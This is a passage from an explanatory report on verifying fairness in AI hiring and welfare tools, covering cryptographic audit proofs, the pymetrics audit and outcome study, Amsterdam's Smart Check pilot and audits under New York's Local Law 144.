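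Process records can also rebut an excuse companies give when outsiders discover a gap. In *OATH*, a paper on cryptographic auditing, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) point out that a company exposed by outside testing alone can call the bias an overlooked bug. The retailer would struggle to say this if its file contained a signed test report showing a ratio of 0.70 and an approval dated the next day. A specific entry also puts its author at greater risk than a vague one, because a claim to have tested 200 résumés on 12 March can be exposed as a lie.

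BABL AI adds that public summaries can help applicants contest a result, seek redress or ask for another selection procedure. Applicants benefit only if they find the summary and understand what it covers. Lam and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which an audit makes a company look respectable without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent. The risk is greatest when readers see a certificate but can't tell which of the six claims the auditor checked.

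### Making records harder to alter

Some cryptographic tools could close part of the gap between a record and the event it describes. The simplest is a tamper-evident log, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

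In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If the retailer later changes its March ratio from 0.70 to 0.80, the March hash no longer matches the copy in the April entry. The retailer could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so it should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the company, such as a time-stamping service, which can sign the hash with the date without seeing the file. The auditor can then be confident that the March entry existed by that date and that nobody has changed it since.

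None of this makes the entry true. An analyst could record a false ratio on 12 March and have it time-stamped within a minute. Automatic logging helps more, because a training system that records every run would show all 20 of the analysts' attempts, including the 19 they would prefer to omit. But they could still run their attempts on a private laptop that isn't connected to the log.

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a file in advance while keeping it secret. The company mixes the file with a random number and publishes a code calculated from the two. Nobody can work out the contents from the code, and the company can't later produce a different file that matches it. If the retailer commits to version 1.4 before an audit, the auditor can detect if it tries to substitute another model during the checks.

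### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a well-known illustration, a woman has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

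Software turns an AI model's calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications. The company then proves that it did them all correctly on the numbers it committed to. The retailer could use this method to prove that version 1.4 has a ratio of 0.93 on a particular set of résumés, while keeping both the model and the résumés secret. This would appeal to companies that refuse to show auditors their models. The main drawback is that proving a calculation often takes orders of magnitude more computing than doing it.

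Shamsabadi et al. (2023), in *Confidential-PROFITT*, applied the idea to decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. They adapted the training method to produce fairer trees and designed a proof that a company had trained its tree fairly. Fairness could mean similar selection rates or similar error rates for two groups. On four standard datasets, the company could convince an auditor in less than two minutes. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the company proves that the finished tree is a valid and fair result on the training data, without proving each training step. If the retailer's training data describe few women, or describe them badly, the proof has the same weakness.

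*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each customer a personal certificate. For a woman applying to the retailer, the certificate would state how far her other details could vary before either that variation or her sex could change the decision. A larger distance is better. Commitments let applicants check that the company used the same model for all of them. On a German credit dataset, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks had at most ten hidden neurons, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be impractical for very large models.

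*FairProof* also tests a different kind of fairness than an impact ratio does. A model that penalises career breaks may treat a man and a woman with identical careers alike, and both could get excellent certificates. But the model could still pass far fewer women than men, because more women take breaks.

OATH checks selection rates on the decisions that real customers receive. The company commits to a model and proves that, on data it chooses, the gap in selection rates between two groups is below a set limit. Whenever a customer asks for a decision, both sides sign the exchange and the customer sends a hash of it to the auditor. Later, the company proves that the gap across all those exchanges is also below the limit. The auditor checks a random sample from each group to make sure the company used the committed model and didn't alter the records.

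The sampling calculation resembles the earlier one for the bank's files. Suppose a company reports a gap that is wrong by an amount ε. To do this, it must falsify at least ε/2 of the records in one of the two groups. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, the chance of catching the company is at least:

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

If the retailer hid 10 percentage points of its gap and the auditor checked 100 men and 100 women, the auditor would have at least a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of detecting it. Franzese and colleagues used 7,600 checks, which would give a company that hid one percentage point about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection.

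In their laptop experiments with logistic regression, a simple kind of model, the first phase took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending on the dataset. Customers waited about a quarter of a second for each decision, and the final audit took about 83 minutes. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), they estimated that the audit would take 9.7 seconds per decision.

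However, OATH poses a legal problem in US hiring. As Franzese and colleagues describe it, the company narrows the gap by setting a separate cut-off score for each group, which US employers may not do by race or sex in employment tests. An employer would need to meet the limit with one cut-off for everybody. The system also requires data on each applicant's group, which many employers don't have.

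In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) focused on larger models, and proved a fairness score for one with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They calculated an upper limit on the gap between groups from the model's parameters and summary statistics about each group, which avoided running the model on thousands of people. A simple model gets a worse score if it gives heavy weight to features on which the groups differ. But the true gap could be well below the limit, so a poor score would not show that a model is unfair.

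For the retailer's reweighting, the most relevant work is on proofs of training, which could show that the retailer did the step as described. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), explains that training is much harder to prove than a single decision because it is long, often random and far more complex. The survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which a company commits to its training data and model and proves that the data produced the model. Auditors can then ask for further calculations on both. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes similar proofs for the later training of language models, designed to catch a company that swaps in forbidden data, skips a training step or changes the settings. With a suitable system, the retailer might prove that it trained version 1.4 with weights of 7.3 on its 1,140 résumés, but it would still have to explain why 7.3 was a good choice.

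### Fitting proofs into an audit

Scaramuzza and colleagues examine how a company could produce such proofs routinely. Their framework, ZKMLOps, divides the work into setting up the calculation, sharing a key, generating the proof and checking it. The company also records each audit's purpose and why it chose a particular kind of proof.

Their main example is a bank that must convince an auditing company that its credit scores come from an approved model and approved data, without revealing the model. In their tests, proving one result from a logistic regression took about half a second, and checking the proof took less. A result from an image model with 3.5 million parameters took just under eight seconds to prove. The software rounds the model's numbers to make the proof possible, so the bank has to check that the rounding error is too small to matter.

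The framework ties every proof to a commitment covering the model and its settings, so retraining the model or changing a setting invalidates all earlier proofs. This is an advantage over a paper certificate, which looks the same even if the software has changed. But a company could keep proving things about the approved model while using another one to serve customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity" gap. They suggest closing it with secure hardware that reports which software is running, a signed public log of the models a company loads, or a hash chain of every input and output.

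They also make clear that the technique does not remove the need for trust. The auditor no longer has to trust the bank to be honest about the calculation, but must trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the bank's files. The auditor must also find out where the approved data came from and whether the proved statement is what the regulator requires. Answering these ordinary audit questions still involves documents and interviews.

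### Whether the data represent the people affected

A company can give a valid proof about a poor dataset. If the retailer tests version 1.4 on 200 résumés from university graduates, it can prove the resulting ratio beyond reasonable doubt. The proof gives no assurance about applicants who left school at 16, because the test included none of them. The proof would still be valid if the retailer had invented all 200 résumés, because it only shows that the ratio was calculated correctly from the data.

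An auditor could supply the data instead. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine published schemes at least partly allow certificates that hold for the audited dataset but not for fresh data. They recommend that auditors choose the data independently, after the company has committed to its model. This protects against a company that prepares for a known test, but the auditor must still decide which people to include. Franzese and colleagues also object that gathering data is slow and expensive, and that a dishonest auditor could rig the selection.

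Zhang and colleagues suggest using official statistics, such as census data, so that the result doesn't depend on one dataset. But applicants for a management traineeship may differ greatly from the population as a whole. Women and men in a region might have the same average experience even if the women and men who apply to this retailer do not.

OATH comes closest to solving the problem because its final check covers the company's actual customers. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of the work, that certificates based on a fixed dataset are unreliable because the people using a service can change and the company can cheat. But the 2024 version assumes that customers give truthful information, that none of them are fake, and that the company, its customers and the auditor don't collude. Fake applicants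 could make the retailer's selection rates look equal, and the proof would still be correct for the records it covered. Those records would also leave out people who never saw the vacancy, and the applicant whose screen reader failed on the upload page, because she never submitted anything for the retailer to sign.

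## Does a verified process produce fair outcomes?

pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, is one of the few companies that have let outsiders examine both their precautions against bias and what their software then did to real applicants. In 2020, researchers from Northeastern University audited the steps pymetrics took before releasing a model, and the company passed. In 2026, a different team published an analysis of more than four million pymetrics recommendations and found racial gaps that those steps should have prevented. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study.

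### How pymetrics tested its models

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics builds a hiring model for an employer. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best people in a job play 12 games that measure traits such as appetite for risk. A pymetrics data scientist trains the model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample in pymetrics's database. Applicants then play the same games, and the model scores how closely they resemble the high performers.

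Before release, the data scientist tests the model on a separate "bias group" whose results were not used in training. This group typically contains over 10,000 past players who stated their race and gender, with equal proportions from each demographic group. The model passes only if the lowest group's pass rate is at least 0.8 times the highest group's, for both gender and race, at two cut-off scores. These are usually the 50th and 70th percentiles, and they divide applicants into "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". If no model is both accurate and fair enough, pymetrics asks the employer to reconsider which staff count as high performers, or abandons the model.

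This is stricter than the standards described earlier, none of which sets a maximum gap between groups. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) also said that it tests its models often on real applicants after release, because the results depend heavily on who applies. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reproduces the written procedure for these tests, which required staff to test each position and location separately and to leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data.

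### The 2020 audit

pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit, as a grant in three instalments under the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*. The auditors say they received all the money before they delivered their findings. pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication, start fixing any problems and have the report mention the fixes, but it could not edit the report. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and his own agreement not to work for a competitor. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the conference paper about the audit, but the university team alone wrote the final report.

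The auditors received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with a data scientist's notes and results. One was the blank template that staff start from. Six came from recent projects. Pymetrics picked five of these at random and chose the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. The eighth notebook came with all the data from a finished project, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. At the end, they watched an employee train, test and release a model, to confirm that the notebooks matched what the company did.

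They asked five questions:

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code test for adverse impact as the documents describe? | Read the code | It applied the four-fifths threshold correctly to two genders and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender directly? | Read the code and checked the training data | No. Only the bias group's data included them |
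| Could a client get a biased model past the test? | Made up misleading data about a client's staff, for example with too many white men | Every attempt failed. The code either found a model that passed or could not produce one |
| Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | Studied the review procedure | The software would not prevent it, but human checks gave reasonable protection |
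| Do assumptions about the data distort the test? | Tried other ways to fill in missing game results | Black players had more missing results, but this barely affected the impact ratios |

The human checks were a checklist and a second reviewer. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model, so pymetrics required data scientists to answer over 100 questions about each model. They had to copy the pass rates into the checklist and explain in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist and the notebook, so a dishonest employee would have needed an accomplice. Wilson and colleagues do not report how often a second reviewer sent a model back. That figure would have been stronger evidence that the reviews worked.

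When a player's result was missing, pymetrics filled the gap with the median for all players. The auditors compared this with six other methods and found that it was the worst at reproducing real results. But the model they examined met the four-fifths threshold with every method they used to fill gaps in the test data, at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their audit left several things out. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths threshold or test combined groups, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and made no claims about versions that pymetrics customised for particular clients. They also excluded back-testing, the company's annual check of deployed models against the people who had actually applied.

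The audit was weaker because it did not check pymetrics' back-testing, which the auditors partly relied on for their confidence in the bias group, the weakest point in the process. This group consisted of past players who had chosen to state their race and gender, so the auditors were concerned that it might not resemble applicants for a particular job. They could not audit its make-up directly. They were reassured partly by data on players' countries and occupations, and partly by pymetrics' statement that it back-tested its models and replaced any that failed.

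The final report's summary also overstates the evidence. It says that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", which the auditors had shown only for the bias group. A client could easily read this as a finding about job applicants.

### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the results. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90, and every group's ratio is above 0.8.

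The researchers then recalculated the ratios for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions where they could assess outcomes for Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) had adverse impact, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.32%) had adverse impact, and they received 14.74% of Asian applications. The share of positions with adverse impact was below 1% for both Hispanic and white applicants.

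If the models had recommended applicants of every race for these positions at the rate of the most successful racial group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read the ones the models did not recommend, so almost all of those probably went no further.

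Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' public summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the software discriminated against their group. In the paper, the main figure, 25.87%, is the share of applications, while 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The summary also says that these tools "increase racial bias". The paper does not establish this, because the researchers had no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

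Testing hundreds of positions creates a statistical problem. If no position had a real gap, testing 772 of them at the usual 5% level would still produce about 39 significant results by chance, although some of those gaps would be too small to fall below the four-fifths threshold. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks all the results from least to most likely to be due to chance, and makes the limit stricter near the top of the list:

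p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ m

Here m is the number of tests and p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With 772 tests, the limit for the 100th smallest p-value is about 0.0065. The method finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. Without the correction, the researchers would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82.

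The method could still exaggerate the gaps because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, as the federal guidelines do. In a position with few applicants, a group will often do best by luck, which makes the others look worse. The significance test reduces this problem but does not account for choosing the comparison group by its results.

Race data were also missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, which may explain why this figure differs from what the company told its auditors in 2020, that over 75% of players completed its survey. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total harm, because they could not count Black and Asian applicants who did not give their race and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people gave it. This is reasonable for the number of people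 affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because the people and employers who supplied the data may differ from those who did not.

The results are worse for groups defined by both race and gender. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men. Part of the increase probably comes from comparing eight groups instead of four, which usually gives a higher top selection rate. Still, the 2020 auditors had agreed not to look at these groups, so they could not have found such a problem.

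None of the audit criteria covered repeated rejection, either. Of the people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected the average 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so someone whose results the models scored poorly could be rejected by one employer after another.

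These findings do not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also did not know how recruiters used the recommendations.

### How pooling hides a gap

As in the earlier example of a supplier with two customers, combined figures can hide a gap, and opposite gaps can cancel out completely. Suppose one company screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each attracts 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

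| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio (Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are exactly equal for Black and white applicants, but Black applicants for the finance job have half the chance of white applicants. In the warehouse job, white applicants are at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.67. The advantage the software gives Black warehouse applicants does not help a Black accountant.

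Pooling jobs can also hide a disadvantage that one group faces in every job. Suppose the warehouse software recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants, and the finance software recommends 40% and 30%. The Black rate is 0.75 times the white rate for both jobs. If 90 of 100 Black applicants want the warehouse job and 70 of 100 white applicants want the finance job, the software recommends 57 of the Black applicants (54 + 3) and 52 of the white ones (24 + 28). Black applicants have the higher pooled rate despite having the lower rate in each job, because more of them applied for the job where the software recommends more people.

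Something like this may have happened at pymetrics, where the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 but the average across positions was 0.84. Some of the difference could instead come from comparing each group with the best-performing group in each position.

An audit can therefore verify pooled figures correctly and still miss adverse impact in individual positions. BABL AI audited the pymetrics platform in June 2023 and passed it on bias testing, governance and risk assessment. The vendor had combined the 2022 results of all its models, as New York's hiring law allows, and reported a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues also had data from 2022 but do not break down their results by year, so it is unknown how many of the positions behind the 0.915 ratio had adverse impact.

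The pooling is hard to excuse as an oversight in the original process, because pymetrics' own written procedure required staff to test each position separately. That test was better than the pooled one whose results the company published.

### Why a model can pass the test and fail in use

The 2020 auditors and the 2026 researchers can both be right, because the auditors established that pymetrics ran a particular test before release, while the researchers measured what happened to applicants afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why the findings differ, so the explanation below is an inference from the published evidence.

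The most likely reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the bias group. Suppose a model recommends 80% of people who make quick decisions in the games and 40% of everybody else. In the bias group, half the Black players and half the white players are quick, so the model recommends 60% of each. But one employer finds most of its white applicants at a careers fair for traders and most of its Black applicants through a general jobs website. If 75% of the white applicants and 25% of the Black applicants are quick, the model recommends 70% and 50%, and the impact ratio drops from 1.0 to 0.71, even though the model is unchanged and the test was done correctly.

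The overall pass rate supports this explanation. A cut-off at the 50th percentile should pass half of the group pymetrics used to set it, but the models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. The applicants therefore seem to have scored differently from that group.

pymetrics may also have relied too much on the same test data. Its software used the bias group to search for a fair combination of features, then used it again to judge the finished model, so some models may have passed by luck. In the project that the auditors examined most closely, the bias group had 10,786 people. With five racial groups of equal size, chance would typically move an impact ratio by about 0.03. That could let through a model with a true ratio of 0.78, but it can't explain a ratio of 0.6.

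Different cut-offs probably explain little of the gap, because the researchers used the "recommended" cut-off, which pymetrics also tested. But some clients may interview only "highly recommended" applicants, and the researchers did not analyse that group separately, so they might have missed further gaps.

Customisation could explain more. Clients could ask pymetrics to drop certain game results, change which groups it tested, or replace the four-fifths threshold with another measure. The 2020 auditors excluded customised models, while the 2026 data covered clients in general. Nobody has published how many of the 82 positions used one.

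The applicants for a job can also change after pymetrics releases a model. If pymetrics back-tested the model once a year, it could reject people unfairly for months before anyone noticed. In some of the 82 positions, back-testing may have worked and led pymetrics to replace the model, since the researchers counted applications from before and after any repair. But pymetrics' rule of excluding groups below 2% of the data could have hidden some gaps. If 90 of the 5,000 applicants who gave their race for a position were Black, staff would have ignored those 90 applicants' results.

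An auditor could settle much of this with the back-testing records, which should show which models failed, when, and how soon pymetrics withdrew them. If the company tested 82 such positions and withdrew none of the models, its process failed, whereas withdrawing most of them within weeks would mean the process was imperfect but working.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam ran a similar experiment with its own system. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to send to fraud investigators. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* later obtained the model and many of the results.

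The city took most of the steps that an auditor would look for. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode, which can reveal ethnicity. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the MIT Technology Review article, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients, objected. The city removed some variables in response, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment.

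Amsterdam also defined fairness before the pilot. It wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in each group, and it measured this by having staff re-investigate past applications without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first results. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

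Amsterdam reweighted the training data, much as the retailer did with version 1.4. Among past applications that deserved investigation, the city gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. It did the opposite for applications that had been in order. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared in testing. Before the pilot, the city announced in a public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

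In the summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications with real problems.

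Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though it could be partly chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.3). The measure also depends on investigators' opinions about which applications deserved attention, and the city admitted that staff could judge this differently.

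Parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the journalists found that the reweighting also widened this gap. The city told the journalists it had not checked for bias against parents. An auditor who compared the city's records with its test plan would have found nothing missing, because the plan did not mention parents.

In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Some staff wanted another year to improve the model. One of its developers pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, according to the city's own analysis.

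Amsterdam's process did not produce a fair model, but it limited the damage because the city measured the results on real applicants within months and someone with the authority to stop the project saw them. Without the pilot, the project's records would have looked excellent, with expert approvals, a documented bias, a recognised remedy and a successful test. pymetrics says it also measured its results after release, but the public learned about the gaps only because the company gave researchers its data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing their data.

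### What older programmes achieved

Researchers have studied the effects of workplace procedures for much longer than they have studied AI audits. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) asked which corporate diversity programmes changed who became a manager. They used the annual workforce reports that 708 US private-sector workplaces filed with the government between 1971 and 2002, and surveyed the employers about when they introduced each programme. This let them compare each workplace before and after a programme began.

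Programmes that made someone responsible for results increased diversity among managers the most. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the group. Diversity training and scoring managers on diversity in their appraisals had the least effect, though they worked better in workplaces that had also put someone in charge. The evidence is observational. Employers chose their own programmes, and those that set up committees may already have been more committed to diversity.

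For AI audits, the study supports criteria that require a named person with real influence over the product. It gives less support to criteria that a company can meet with a training course or a policy document. But having someone in charge was not enough at pymetrics, which named a vice-president as the accountable person in its 2023 audit. The study also relied on workforce reports that the EEOC has now voted to stop collecting, so researchers will find it harder to check whether AI audits have similar effects.

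The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered one reason why ineffective procedures survive. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), based on a survey of 346 organisations, she argued that US civil rights law left employers unsure what compliance required, so they created visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These showed attention to the law without necessarily changing who got hired or promoted. She called them symbolic, though she accepted that some could also bring real change.

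In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to accept such procedures as evidence that employers treated people fairly, without examining whether the procedures worked.

The same could happen with AI audits. "Appropriate" measures against bias is as vague a phrase as "equal opportunity" was in the 1960s, and companies, consultants and auditors are now deciding what it means in practice. A judge who sees a certificate with 14 passes may not ask whether any of the 14 criteria required the company to reduce a gap. California's employment rules offer some protection because they make the quality of the testing relevant too. Edelman's work gives a reason to be wary of laws that treat passing an audit as a defence, though it can't show how often AI audits will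 be symbolic.

Certification has improved results in some fields. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used federal injury data to compare US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety, with similar uncertified ones. Like an AI management standard, OHSAS 18001 requires companies to identify risks, assign responsibilities and check their own work, but it does not set a maximum number of injuries. The certified workplaces were already safer before certification, and afterwards their injuries and illnesses fell by about 20% relative to the others. Since companies volunteered for certification, some other change at the same time could explain part of the improvement.

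Stronger evidence that outside checks can work comes from California, where the safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that had been equally eligible. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected employers were already more careful. But these were government inspectors who examined actual working conditions and could impose penalties, unlike a private auditor who reads a company's files.

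Safety also differs from hiring in how employers learn about failure. When a machine injures someone, colleagues see it, the employer often pays, and the safety manager can look for the cause. When software rejects a qualified applicant, the employer never learns what it lost. Accidents therefore lead employers to correct safety procedures, but employers have no similar prompt to correct a hiring procedure unless they count its decisions by group for each job. pymetrics was well placed to do this, but it had no race data for most of its applicants, so even careful back-testing could have missed many of the people it was supposed to protect.

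## What does outcome testing show, and where does it fail?

Researchers found the racial gaps at pymetrics only when they counted the software's results for real applicants, job by job. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to do a simpler version of this count and publish their automated hiring tools' results by sex and race. It was one of the first laws of its kind, and researchers and a state auditor have since examined how well it works.

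### What New York's law requires

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. The New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), the text of the law, bars an employer from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The vendor has no such duty. But it may commission an audit that its customers then rely on, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

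The auditor must be independent. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve or list auditors.

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The published summary must include these rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

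The law sets no failing ratio, so if the retailer hired in New York with version 1.2 of its résumé software, it could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software. DCWP's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although employers must still obey the laws against discrimination. Applicants can sue or complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The law requires an independent auditor but no proof that anybody tried to reduce bias, which is why some auditors have added criteria on governance and risk.

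A law like this could still work through publicity. Applicants might avoid an employer with poor figures, and lawyers might investigate it. But that depends on employers publishing their audits and on the audits describing what happens to each employer's own applicants.

### Few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues searched systematically for the audits and notices that the law requires and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. Employers had posted them in different parts of their websites, where job seekers would have trouble finding them.

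This does not prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these. If a recruiter gives equal weight to a software score, a cover letter and an interview, the tool isn't covered, and an outsider can't see how the recruiter weighs them. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

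Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The 2% figure is very low, but it is not a compliance rate, because not all such software falls under the law.

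The researchers knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool remains in use.

Groves and colleagues interviewed the people who carry out these audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed. Groves and colleagues also analysed public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced the law's definition of a covered tool and its lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age.

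### What the published audits contain

About 75% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found used historical data, meaning records of the tool assessing real candidates. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. The city allows test data when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, but sets no standard for significance or test data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so on average they wouldn't differ between groups even if the real tool's scores did.

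When an auditor uses historical data, it can pool records from several employers and different kinds of job, and the pooled ratio can look good while individual jobs have large gaps, as at pymetrics. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same analyses.

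The researchers also couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides every group's rate by the highest rate.

Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios from their 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because reports in the first study had about 30 ratios on average, so 4% amounts to roughly one low ratio per report. All of the low ratios in the second study involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

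Published audits may also give too favourable a picture of hiring tools in general, because an employer that doesn't like its figures has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. Nobody knows how often this happens.

Missing information about applicants is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. With x unknown applicants, the range is:

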